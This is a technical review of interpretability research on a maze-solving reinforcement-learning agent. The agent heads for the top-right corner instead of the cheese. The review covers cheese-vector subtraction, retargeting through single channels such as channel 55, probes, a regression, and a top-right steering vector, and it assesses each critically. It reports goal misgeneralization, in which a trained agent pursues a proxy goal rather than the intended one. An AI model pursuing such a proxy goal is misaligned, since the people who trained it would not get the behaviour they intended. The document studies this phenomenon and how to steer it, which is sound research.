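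Grietzer and Turner did not use the agent's logits either. Their regression predicts the outcome of a whole run, which depends on dozens of separate decisions, whereas additive composition is a claim about the log-odds of a single move. They suspected that logits from around the decision square would have shown the effect of straight-line distance more clearly, but collecting them would have taken a lot of extra work.

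Accuracy is also a coarse measure of fit. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%, whether that is 55% or 95%. A model whose log-odds are off by 2 in many mazes can therefore score as well as one that gets them exactly right. The team also plotted how often the mouse gets the cheese for each position of the cheese relative to the corner. The relation was clear but curved, and a curve like this can make correlated distances seem to interact when they don't.

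Even with interaction terms, the regression would test whether the effects of the distances add up, not whether the influences do. Suppose the cheese contributes 6 to the log-odds when it is near both the corner and the fork, being far from either halves that contribution, and the corner always contributes −3. The log-odds are then +3 when the cheese is near both, 0 when it is far from one of them, and −1.5 when it is far from both. The two influences add up exactly, but the distances interact, because the contrast between the four cases is −1.5 − 0 − 0 + 3 = +1.5. If the log-odds in the same four cases were instead +3, +1, +1 and −1, the distances would not interact, but a network with a single influence could produce this pattern as easily as one with several.

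The regression also measures only the balance between cheese and corner. If the mouse takes the cheese less often when the cheese is far from the corner, the cheese's influence may be weaker there, or the corner's may be stronger. Separating these possibilities requires observing the mouse without cheese.

### Where the mouse goes when it ignores the cheese

The mouse stops early in seed 0, which shows that the corner pull is not simply a goal of reaching the corner. In two other mazes that Mini and colleagues show, the arrows lead to the top centre. They had expected one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first they dismissed such mazes as exceptions. After finding several, they withdrew the description of the agent as combining "get cheese" with "go to the top-right region". They still think the agent has some kind of top-right goal.

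It is unclear how common this is. Mini and colleagues chose which vector fields to show because they were interesting and small enough to read, and they warn that the selection gives a slanted view. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an independent student project on the same network, states that the mouse gets stuck in an unexpected place only very rarely. The regression can't show how often it happens, because it records only whether the mouse got the cheese. A run that ends halfway up the right-hand side counts the same as a run to the corner.

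A habit of pressing "up" and "right" would also bring the mouse to the upper right in many mazes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) drew their own mazes to test for this habit in an agent from Langosco and colleagues. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%, which is consistent with both the habit and heading for the corner. They then built a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step to the left, but the agent could also move up. It went left with a probability of 96%, so at least in this maze it followed the route to the corner rather than a habit of moving up.

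In another of their mazes, the mouse was already in the top-right corner and the cheese was further to the left. The agent moved down with a probability of about 51% and left with less than 10%. A mouse that treated the corner as a goal in itself might be expected to stay there, and one that treated it as a stage on the way to the cheese should go left. The result surprised Trim and Grayston, who had considered the idea that the corner serves as a subgoal. Each of their findings comes from a single maze, so the findings are more useful for ruling out simple rules than for establishing what the agent usually does.

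*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looked for the source of these tendencies in the last convolutional layer. The total activation of channel 121 in that layer is high when the path to the cheese leads up. The project collected 25×25 mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and this total was above 30. When the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 squares, up led to it in 99.5% of 1,000 mazes, and up was the agent's most likely move in nearly all of them. When the cheese was elsewhere, up was still the most likely move in 95% of mazes, but it led to the cheese in only 39% and to the corner in the other 61%. A second channel showed almost the same pattern for moves to the right. The further the cheese was from the corner, the less often channel 121 indicated the way to it, which agrees with the regression.

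These channels make it harder to describe the agent as having two separate influences, one for the cheese and one for the corner. The same signal indicates the way to the cheese in mazes like those used in training, and often the way to the corner in other mazes. The comparison probably exaggerates this difference, because decision squares in the training-like mazes are closer to both destinations and the project did not correct for this.

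### Mazes without walls

In September 2024, another independent researcher published a study of the agent in 15×15 mazes with all the walls removed. If the agent were simply heading for the corner, the arrows of the vector field would point there from every square. They did only near the edges and in the other corners. In the middle of the maze, the agent had no clear preference for any direction. This can't be explained by the agent being indifferent between two equally short routes, because an agent that moved up half the time and right half the time would have a long diagonal arrow pointing at the corner.

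The researcher then placed cheese in each corner in turn and near the centre, and compared the vector fields with and without it. The cheese strongly changed the agent's behaviour on nearby squares but had almost no effect further away. This comparison is more direct than the regression because it measures what the cheese adds on each square. It suggests that the cheese's influence varies with the situation, whether or not the corner's pull also changes.

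The researcher next tested whether the network stops representing distant cheese or represents it without acting on it, using probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. The training data covered all positions of the mouse and the cheese, and half of the examples had no cheese. The probes detected the cheese perfectly in most layers and with 90% accuracy at the policy output, although the researcher had expected probes on late layers to fail when the mouse was far from the cheese. A probe needed more than 100 activations to detect the cheese reliably after the first residual block, but only one at the middle layer, where Mini and colleagues made their edits.

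Information about the cheese thus reaches the late layers even when it barely affects the mouse's moves, as one would expect if a context gate scaled down the cheese influence at a distance. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the network uses it. The result at the policy output also suggests that distant cheese still changes the logits slightly, so the influence may fade with distance instead of switching off. Such small changes would be hard to see in a vector field.

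The researcher also measured how much the cheese changed the activations in each layer. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved away from it along the diagonal. Through the second IMPALA block, the change was about the same wherever the mouse stood. From the third block on, it varied with the mouse's distance from the cheese, most of all in the fully connected layer. In that layer, the change was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly disappeared about four squares away. Every step away from the cheese on this diagonal is also a step towards the top-right corner, so the measurement cannot separate the effects of the two distances.

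The researcher says the cheese's influence sets in abruptly when the mouse comes close. Grietzer and Turner, who studied ordinary mazes, had the impression that the effect of distance was fairly smooth and had no threshold. Their regression doesn't show which description is right, because they used a model in which the effect is always smooth.

Mazes without walls are also very different from the agent's training mazes, where corridors were one square wide and the mouse always had walls around it. Squares along an edge are closer to what the agent saw in training because they have a wall on one side. The corner pull may be absent from the middle of an empty maze because the image there is too unfamiliar for the network to process normally. If so, we can infer little from its absence about how strong the pull is in ordinary mazes. An empty maze also has no decision square, so the agent never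 has to give up one destination for the other. The study covers one network and one maze size and, as its author notes, it found correlations but did not change any activations to see what the agent would do.

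## Subtracting the cheese vector

The first edit Mini and colleagues tried on the agent's activations worked. Turner suggested it after reading about "truth vectors" in language models. The idea was to measure how the network's activations differ when there is cheese in the maze, then subtract that difference while the mouse is moving.

### Computing and applying the vector

The procedure starts with two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without. The mouse is on its starting square in both. A researcher runs the network on each image, records the 32,768 activations at the middle layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. If A(c, x) stands for the activations with the cheese at c and the mouse at x, and ∅ means that there is no cheese, the cheese vector is

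v = A(c, start) − A(∅, start)

From then on, whenever the network processes an image of that maze, the researcher adds αv to the activations at the middle layer. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. The vector stays the same as the mouse moves, so the edit adds a constant to each activation in the layer. Mini and colleagues tried to find better values of α, but this made no appreciable difference.

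In a follow-up post, Turner explains that the team tried subtracting the vector at every available layer and chose the one where the result seemed interesting.

### Where the edit is exact

On the starting square, subtracting the vector v from A(c, start) gives A(∅, start). Every later layer gets its input from this one, so the network's output is exactly what it would be without cheese. But the researcher keeps subtracting the same vector after the mouse has moved. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only two activations. On the starting square they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the vector is (1, 1). If they are (0, 0) when the mouse is at the top right, subtraction turns them into (−1, −1), which an image without cheese might never produce.

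A little algebra shows how far the edit is from deleting the cheese. Let d(x) = A(c, x) − A(∅, x) be the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at x. The vector is d(start), so

A(c, x) − v = A(∅, x) + [d(x) − d(start)]

The term in brackets is the error. It is zero if the cheese makes the same difference wherever the mouse is.

For some squares, subtracting the cheese vector is guaranteed to be the same as deleting the cheese, because the convolutions before the middle layer have a short reach. The cheese affects a patch of at most 10×10 activations in each channel, and the mouse's patch is about as large. Only activations in both patches can contribute to the error. The patches don't overlap when the mouse and the cheese are about ten activations apart horizontally or vertically, which is about 16 maze squares. The guarantee holds when both the starting square and the mouse's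 current square are that far from the cheese.

When the mouse is closer to the cheese, the result depends on what the network has learned. The study of mazes without walls found that the cheese changed the activations at this depth by about the same amount wherever the mouse stood. That suggests a small error, although changes of the same size can differ in direction.

### The test on a hundred mazes

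Mini and colleagues tested the subtraction in seeds 0 to 99. At each decision square, they compared the agent's action probabilities with and without it. The median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The move towards the corner became much more likely, while the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of the cheese move in only one maze, by 0.005.

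The log-odds of the cheese move over everything else fell from +1.45 (a probability of 0.81) to −3.48 (a probability of 0.03). This drop of about 4.9 means the odds fell by a factor of almost 140.

This calculation treats the two medians as if they came from one maze, which can be misleading. Suppose the probabilities in three mazes are 0.50, 0.81 and 0.99 before the edit and 0.01, 0.60 and 0.03 after it. The median falls from 0.81 to 0.03, but in the maze that started at 0.81 the log-odds drop by only about 1. The actual results are less extreme, since the edit brought the probability close to zero in most of the hundred mazes. Still, 0.03 and 0.003 look almost the same on a plot of probabilities but differ by 2.3 in log-odds, so the effect could vary a lot between mazes.

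### Random numbers and misplaced vectors

Any large enough change to the activations, in any direction, might make the mouse miss the cheese. To rule this out, the team added random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector, which made the policy somewhat incoherent. When the team subtracted the cheese vector instead, the mouse still found its way through the maze, so general damage does not explain why it ignores the cheese.

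The random numbers may have been more disruptive than the cheese vector. The cheese vector is zero outside the cheese's patch, so subtracting it leaves at least 156 of the 256 positions in each channel unchanged. If the random numbers covered the whole layer, they also disrupted information about walls far from the cheese.

A real cheese vector from a different maze is a closer comparison. When Mini and colleagues applied the vector from seed 0 in seed 3, it had no effect, and they report that vectors usually fail to transfer between mazes. An edit with the size and structure of a cheese vector therefore changes the mouse's route only if it also suits the maze.

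### Adding the vector

The team first hypothesized that the vector controlled the strength of the agent's general motivation to get cheese. Adding the vector should then have made the agent seek cheese more often, but it had almost no effect in the hundred mazes.

The upper limit on probabilities can't explain the null result by itself, because the mouse's probability of going for the cheese still had room to rise. A push as strong as the subtraction's, but in the opposite direction, would raise the log-odds from 1.45 to about 6.4 and the probability from 0.81 to about 0.998. Even a quarter of that push would raise the probability to 0.94. These figures again treat the median as a single maze, but half of the mazes started below the median and had even more room. For example, a full-strength push would take a maze from 0.30 to 0.98.

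The effect must level off between the middle layer and the logits. If the later layers responded linearly, reversing the sign of the edit would reverse its effect. It does not, so some ReLUs or pooling steps must switch.

A single ReLU is enough to produce such an asymmetry. Let s be the strength of the cheese signal, which is normally 1, 0 after subtraction and 2 after addition. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(1 − s), and the log-odds of the cheese move fall by 4.9 times its output. The unit outputs 1 when s is 0, and 0 when s is 1 or 2, so subtracting the vector lowers the log-odds by 4.9 and adding it does nothing. The unit in effect detects missing cheese. This is only an illustration, and many other arrangements would have the same effect.

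Researchers could plot the log-odds against α from −1 to +1 to see where the response levels off. A switch like the one in the example would produce a sharp bend at zero, and gradual saturation would produce a smooth curve.

A stronger cheese signal does matter in some cases. When the team later edited a single cheese-tracking channel to attract the mouse to a chosen square, a value about nine times normal worked better than the normal value. Turner also notes that in seed 0, adding the cheese vector increases cheese-seeking in the network trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares. He lists the asymmetry in the n=5 agent among the results he cannot explain.

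The null result is evidence against a simple dial but, like any uneven response to a single vector, not against additive composition.

### Hiding the cheese

Peli Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector makes the network unable to detect cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would then strengthen the signal at a place where the network already detects cheese, which might not change anything. The hypothesis also explains why the vector from seed 0 failed in seed 3. In the team's account, however, both results came before the hypothesis, so they support it less strongly than a successful prediction would.

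The hypothesis did make a new prediction, that a cheese vector should work in any maze with cheese at the same place. Seeds 0 and 795 have different layouts but cheese at the same position. When Mini and colleagues subtracted seed 0's vector in seed 795, the mouse ignored the cheese. They found that vectors often transfer if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Two squares correspond to only about 1.3 activations at the middle layer, and the next pooling step blurs positions further, so a signal tied to a place should tolerate a shift of about this size.

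A cheese vector from one maze could easily have been useless in another, because the activations around the cheese also depend on the nearby walls. Its transfer between mazes suggests that the cheese changes the middle layer's activations in much the same way whatever the walls look like.

Grietzer's hypothesis also implies that subtracting the vector should make the agent behave as if the maze had no cheese. In seeds 0 and 12, the vector fields for these two conditions are nearly identical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two conditions are the same by definition on the starting square, and sometimes on squares far from the cheese. Their agreement on the other squares is still evidence for the hypothesis.

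The two vector fields differ in seed 7, and Mini and colleagues mention that this happens in a few mazes. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. In their first write-up they were more sceptical, stating that the edited policy does not act as if it couldn't see the cheese. The difference in seed 7 could arise even if no other cheese-seeking mechanism survived the edit. If the mouse's position changes how the network registers nearby cheese, d(x) differs from d(start), and the subtraction removes too much or too little of the signal.

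Pictures of a few mazes can't show how good the approximation is overall. That would require measuring the same probabilities at the hundred decision squares after deleting the cheese from the images. If the median were also about 0.03, and the two probabilities matched in each maze, hiding the cheese would account for nearly the whole effect.

The choice of layer is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A reader of the first write-up expected the subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network. At the input, it would erase the cheese from the picture, and it should do the same in later layers that are still decoding the image. The reader suggested that the network starts planning its moves at the layer where the method stops working. In layers before the middle one, the patches are smaller and the error should be too, so the method should work at least as well there. Yet Turner found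 only one layer interesting. Comparing the effect at every layer would be a good test of Grietzer's idea.

### What the subtraction removes

With the vector subtracted, the mouse ignores the cheese and still travels competently towards the upper right, so the corner pull doesn't need the cheese signal. But the unedited agent also heads that way in mazes without cheese, so if the edit only hides the cheese, it adds little new evidence about the corner pull. It does show that a researcher can remove the cheese signal halfway through the network without damaging what the agent needs to find its way.

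The way the team computed the vector also suggests that it captures what is in the maze rather than a preference for cheese. The agent has no memory, so its activations at a given fork are the same whether it then goes to the cheese or to the corner. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) tests steering on memoryless networks trained to reach a goal by either of two routes. Subtracting the average activations of lower-route runs from those of upper-route runs, then adding the difference to later passes, left the probability of taking the upper route almost unchanged, at 0.41 compared with 0.43 without the edit. The two kinds of run have identical activations at the fork, so the difference reflects only the squares that the agent visited afterwards. A vector built from the gradients of the action probabilities raised the probability to 0.82. The cheese vector avoids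 the problem of identical activations because it compares two different images, but for the same reason it cannot separate wanting the cheese from detecting it.

A reader raised a similar objection to the team's work on the cheese-tracking channels, asking why the team described them as part of the agent's motivation instead of its belief about where the cheese is. Turner answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to wherever the cheese is, so changing the believed location is one way of changing the motivation. This use of the word is consistent, but it is so broad that covering the cheese on the screen would also count as removing an influence.

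In the additive formula, hiding the cheese sets the gate of the cheese influence to zero but leaves the mechanism that produces that influence unchanged. One could check this by putting a second piece of cheese elsewhere in the maze and subtracting only the vector for the first. If the subtraction only hides cheese at one location, the second piece should still attract the mouse.

Later in the network, the two tendencies are harder to separate because channel 121 can signal "up" on the way to either the cheese or the top-right corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* set this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where moving up is seldom useful. This raised the share of mazes in which the mouse reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. The edit weakened a push towards the top-right corner, but in other mazes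 the same channel helps the mouse reach the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector avoids this problem because it acts on the cheese signal before the network turns it into directions.

It is less clear whether the corner pull keeps its original strength. Suppose that at a decision square the cheese move has probability 0.81, the corner move 0.15 and all other moves combined 0.04. If the edit lowered only the logit of the cheese move, until its probability was 0.03, the other probabilities would grow in proportion, to about 0.77 for the corner move and 0.20 for the other moves. In the hundred mazes, however, the probability of other moves hardly changed. If it stays at 0.04 in this example, the corner move rises to 0.93, and its log-odds over the other moves increase by 1.8. The cheese influence may normally lower the logit of the corner move as well as raise that of the cheese move, so removing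 it would have this effect even if the corner pull were unchanged. Or the corner pull may become stronger when the network detects no cheese. Alternatively, the other moves may have had probabilities so close to zero that a fivefold increase was too small to notice.

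## Retargeting the agent through single channels

The cheese vector changes many channels of the middle layer at once, so subtracting it doesn't show which of them matter. Peli Grietzer looked through the affected channels one at a time and found that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and nothing else in its behaviour seemed to change.

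### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Turner and Grietzer moved the cheese around in a maze editor while watching plots of the activations. They found eleven cheese-tracking channels among the 128 (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), in which a pattern of activations visibly moved with the cheese. Because they chose these channels by eye, they may have missed others that represent the cheese's position less visibly, for example only in combination with other channels.

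In channel 55, the activation at the cheese is normally about 0.6, and the negative activations are around −0.2. The ReLU at the start of the next residual block stops the negative values, but they can still reach later layers through the addition at the block's end. The team suspected that the negative values were noise and that only the positive ones mattered.

### Swapping activations between mazes

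If the eleven channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, their activations should be interchangeable between any two mazes with cheese in the same place. The team tested this by resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the eleven channels' activations into the forward pass for the first maze, and then ran the later layers.

Mini and colleagues did this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when the second maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

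Even if the hypothesis were exactly right, the first figure would be below 100%. The new location may lie in the same direction from the fork as the old one, or the agent may be one that would ignore cheese there anyway. The other 117 channels also come from an image with the cheese in its original position. The 11% is harder to explain under the hypothesis, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also carry some other information that weakly affects behaviour. However, counting changes in the top action is a crude measure, because the top action stays the same if the probability of the cheese move falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but can change if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

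In a second test, the team measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities in the first 30 seeds, averaged over all free squares. For comparison, they also resampled eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

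As the hypothesis predicts, the cheese's location matters for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the random ones. But the hypothesis also predicts a figure close to zero in the top left cell. The figure is 0.88%, which is 70% of the change with randomly placed cheese and larger than either figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely correct.

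They suggest that they may have selected channels with a large influence of any kind. Channel 55 alone produced an average change of 0.18% with cheese in the same place and 0.31% with cheese in a random place, while channel 52, which they picked at random, produced 0.06% in both cases. They also note that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones. In a maze with 150 free squares, shifting 90% of the probability from one move to another only at the fork would produce an average change of just 0.6 percentage points. A reader suggested giving more weight to the squares where the mouse spends more time.

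Resampling also showed that the agent responds to a cheese location taken from another maze much as it responds to real cheese. The mouse headed for the top right when the activations came from a maze with cheese there, but it usually went to the top right even when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right.

### Editing one activation

Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and tried it without first recording a prediction. The edit sets a single activation in the channel to +5.5 every time the network processes an image. The image and the other 32,767 activations in the layer stay the same. The mouse then often goes to the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited position, even if the cheese is somewhere else. The team chose +5.5 by trying a range of values in seed 0.

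They also replaced the whole channel with an artificial version that was −0.2 everywhere except at the target. This attracted the mouse to the target about as well, which supports the idea that the pattern of negative values is unimportant. The mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement erased the cheese's own positive values from the channel.

The edit doesn't always work. In seed 0, it was reliable for targets in the top half of the maze but less so in the bottom half. The team also published results for the first three mazes from a random draw, editing all eleven channels in each, and the edits had little effect in one of them. When Mini and colleagues reused a set of edits to channel 55 in other mazes of the same size, the mouse's most likely path did not change in some of them. In reply to a reader, Turner guessed that editing about eleven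 activations would draw the mouse to the far top left of the largest mazes 50% of the time and to the far bottom right 14% of the time.

### Scoring every square

To measure retargeting over a whole maze, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and made each free square the target in turn. They scored each target by its normalized path probability. If the shortest path from the starting square to the target has t steps, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability of the correct action aᵢ on square sᵢ, the score is

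P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

This score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the path. A mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 whether the path is short or long. The team displayed the scores as heatmaps, colouring each square by its score.

On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695, using a value of +1.0 in each. This difference compounds over the length of a path. If the mouse takes each step correctly with probability 0.647, it completes a ten-step path without a mistake with probability 0.013. At 0.695 per step, that probability doubles to 0.026.

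These two probabilities exclude runs in which the mouse pauses or turns back and still arrives, so they are not success rates. An average score also doesn't show how much targets differ. If half the targets scored 0.95 and the other half 0.344, the average would still be 0.647, but the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away about 30% of the time.

The score can also hide a failure at a fork. Suppose a path has 40 steps, and the mouse takes 39 of them with probability 0.98 but makes the correct turn at the fork with probability only 0.05. The score is 0.91, although the mouse nearly always goes the wrong way at the fork. On a five-step path with the same probabilities, the score is 0.54. Testing for addition requires the log-odds at the fork, which the heatmaps don't show.

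Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues reason that if cheese affected behaviour only through the eleven channels, the edits would probably have worked equally well, so there must be other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. The small effect of setting channel 55 to zero also indicates that the network has several copies of the cheese's location. There seems to be redundancy in later layers too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* set 16 important channels in the last convolutional layer to zero in a test maze. The vector field changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

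Another possible explanation for the advantage of real cheese is that the edits imitate it poorly. Real cheese changes a whole patch of activations in each channel, while the edits change one activation per channel to a hand-tuned value. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by copying all the activations of the eleven channels from an image with cheese on the target square. If real cheese still worked better, other channels would have to be responsible.

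### Distance from the path to the corner

The heatmaps show that the mouse is easiest to attract to squares on or near the path from its starting square to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured this in the first 100 seeds by editing seven of the eleven channels, using a value of +2.3 in each. The average score was about 0.9 for targets on the path to the corner, fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from the path, and levelled off at around 0.2.

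The unedited agent is also less likely to visit squares far from this path. To account for that, the team divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit made the target easier to reach.

A constant push towards the target and a fixed corner pull could produce the falling scores without any context gate. Suppose the mouse has two options on every square. The corner pull adds 2 to the log-odds of the move towards the corner, and the edit adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the move towards the target. The route to the target follows the path to the corner and then branches off. On the shared part, both favour the same move, so its log-odds are 3.5. After the branch they oppose each other, so the log-odds of the move towards the target are −0.5.

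| Steps from the corner path to the target | Score without the edit | Score with the edit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 2.43 |

Both scores fall with distance, because the mouse has to take more of its steps against the pull toward the corner. The ratio rises, because adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies a small probability by more than a large one. The measured ratio instead peaks at about 5 for targets near the path to the corner and then declines.

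A context gate that weakens the push towards distant targets would explain the decline. If the edit added only 0.5 for the target 30 steps away, the ratio there would be 1.39 instead of 2.43. A corner pull that gets stronger with distance would not, because it would raise the ratio further.

The evidence for a gate is indirect. Only large mazes contain squares very far from the path to the corner, and the edits work less well in large mazes, so the decline may partly reflect maze size. A few squares that the unedited agent almost never visits can also have very large ratios and dominate an average. A better test would measure how much the edit changes the log-odds at forks at different distances from the target, since a constant push would produce the same change at every fork.

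If there is a gate, it must act after the middle layer, since the researchers set the same value at every target. This fits the finding in *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* that real cheese is easy to detect at the middle layer wherever the mouse is, while its effect on later layers fades with distance. The study also trained probes, again in mazes without walls, to estimate the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese. A probe using 10,000 activations from the middle layer explained 98% of the variation in this distance. Even a single activation was noticeably informative after the first residual block of the next IMPALA block. The cheese's effect also starts to fade with distance there, so a gate at that point could use the distance information, although the probes don't show that the network does.

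A gate of this kind would depend on the distance between the mouse and the target, whereas the regression found a strong effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner. The two distances are hard to separate in the heatmap data because a target far from the path to the corner is also far from the fork where the mouse has to leave that path.

### The claim about subshards

Turner expected each shard to contain smaller circuits, which he calls "subshards", and considers the circuits that receive input from the cheese-tracking channels to be an example. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 steers the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that later layers use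 channels 42 and 55 very differently. They could not say when channel 42 has a strong effect.

The agent also copes with contradictory signals, which is another argument for separate circuits. When the team edits channel 55 alone, the other ten channels still represent the cheese in its real position. Turner points out that the agent might have used the cheese's location to work out where the top-right corner was. If it had, contradictory signals from channels 55 and 88 could have seriously impaired its navigation, but the mouse often went straight to the chosen target.

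Researchers can edit one channel without disrupting the rest, but this does not show that the channels' effects add up. The interaction contrast for two channels, such as 55 and 88, would test that. The published averages for one channel and for eleven cannot replace this test, because the single channel was set to +5.5 and the eleven to +1.0, and nobody measured the other ten channels without channel 55.

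*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* proposes that influences combine roughly additively at the end of the network. Under this hypothesis, many components each push for a particular move, the last layers somehow aggregate the pushes, and the mouse goes to the cheese if the total push towards it exceeds the total push towards the corner. The project identified ten channels that seem to favour particular directions, including channel 123 for down and channel 112 for left, but did not measure whether the effects of two channels add up.

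### Belief or motivation

A reader posting as CatGoddess suggested that channel 55 encodes a belief about the cheese's location. CatGoddess argued that when the cheese moves, the agent's model of where the cheese is should change, but its desire for cheese need not. A signal that follows the cheese around the maze therefore looks more like a belief than a motivation.

Grietzer offered a second answer, in addition to Turner's broad definition of motivation. Several channels encode the cheese's location, but each seems to start a different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer therefore regards each channel as a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. The unusual effect of channel 42 supports this view, because editing any one of eleven interchangeable copies of a single shared belief should have the same effect. The view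 is also compatible with CatGoddess's point, because several motivations could each use their own copy of a belief.

Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not motivations themselves. CatGoddess agreed, but doubted that editing beliefs would give researchers much control over more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, researchers may be unable to reliably predict which change to its beliefs would make it, for example, put red balls in a blue basket. Other parts of the agent might allow such control, and CatGoddess would reserve the word "values" for those. Turner agreed that editing beliefs has limits and replied that the project mainly aimed to understand how learned motivations are structured.

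One reader had made a similar distinction before the results came out. Turner had asked about changing the agent's destination without harming its maze-solving, and this reader gave the lowest answer, about 12%, but only for edits less trivial than changing where the agent perceives the cheese. Retargeting through channel 55 may be the kind of edit the reader excluded.

The network's value output, which estimates future reward, could provide some evidence about how broadly the edit acts. If the edit makes the whole network treat the target as the cheese's location, the estimate should change much as it does when real cheese is there. If the edit changes the mouse's moves but not this estimate, channel 55 feeds something narrower than a general representation of the cheese.

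In the additive formula, editing the cheese's apparent location changes which moves the cheese influence makes more likely. If the context gate depends on that location, the edit also changes the gate. To vary only the strength of the cheese influence, an experimenter would have to keep the apparent location fixed and edit something later in the network.

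## Adding a top-right vector and combining it with the cheese vector

The cheese vector and the channel edits all work through the cheese's location. To test whether influences add up, researchers also need an edit that acts on the corner pull. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner presents one, the top-right vector. A teammate had argued that if steering vectors worked in general, the maze agent should have more than one. Turner had looked for others in January and found none, but his first new idea, which he gave a 30% chance of working, succeeded.

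### Opening a path to the corner

Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more inclined to go to the top right when the squares it can reach there extend closer to the extreme corner. To turn this into a vector, a researcher takes a maze m and makes a second version, m′, with an extra corridor that leads to the extreme top-right corner. The mouse is on its starting square in both versions, and the cheese stays where it was. If A(m, c, x) stands for the middle-layer activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at x, the top-right vector is

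w = A(m′, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

The researcher then adds βw to the middle layer every time the network processes an image. The new square has to be connected to the rest of the maze, because in Turner's experience an isolated empty square in the corner is not enough.

The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues gives a different formula, A(m, c, start) − A(m′, ∅, start), which reverses the order of subtraction and removes the cheese from the opened maze. The formula in their appendix subtracts the original maze from the opened one, as Turner's post does. The printed order must be a mistake. Taken literally, the formula equals −w + v′, where v′ is the cheese vector for the opened maze. Adding it would amount to subtracting the top-right vector and adding a cheese vector, and the team found that neither has much effect.

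The missing cheese would matter even with the order corrected, because the vector would be w − v′ and adding it would also hide the cheese. Some of its effect at decision squares would be the cheese vector's effect, and an experiment combining the two vectors would apply the same edit twice. Turner states that the cheese is the same in both mazes, so the missing cheese is probably a misprint too.

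On the starting square, adding w to A(m, c, start) gives exactly A(m′, c, start), so the network responds as if the corridor were in the image. Because the early convolutions have a short reach, this also holds wherever the mouse is at least about 16 squares from the corridor, horizontally or vertically. If the corridor is short, those positions cover roughly the left third and the bottom third of a full-sized maze. There, adding the vector can only reproduce what Grietzer had already seen. The edit could have failed in the rest of the maze, or in a different maze.

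### What adding the vector does

In seed 0, the unedited mouse stops on the right-hand side, far below the corner. With the vector added at β = 1, it goes to the extreme top right. Turner shows similar changes in seeds 2 and 22. Most of the change in seed 0 is in the upper right quadrant, whereas the decision square is near the middle of the maze. In that seed, the vector mainly changes where the mouse ends up after passing the decision square, rather than strengthening the corner's pull at that square.

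Mini and colleagues measured how adding the vector changed the agent's choice at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it raised the probability of moving towards the corner, an effect they describe as strong. They give no median for this effect, so we can't estimate the change in log-odds as we could for the cheese vector.

The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and in seed 1, which is only 3×3, it had none. Turner adds that the agent is also harder to retarget in small mazes and that he doesn't know why, but Mini and colleagues report that retargetability decreases with maze size. These findings can both be true if the mouse easily reaches most squares of a small maze without any edit, because its scores are then high but an edit can't improve them much.

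Turner also varied the strength of the vector in seed 0.

| β | Effect in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Not much stronger; in the right-most column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Still roughly reasonable behaviour; up is more likely in the right-most column |
| 20 | Down or left becomes much more likely everywhere |

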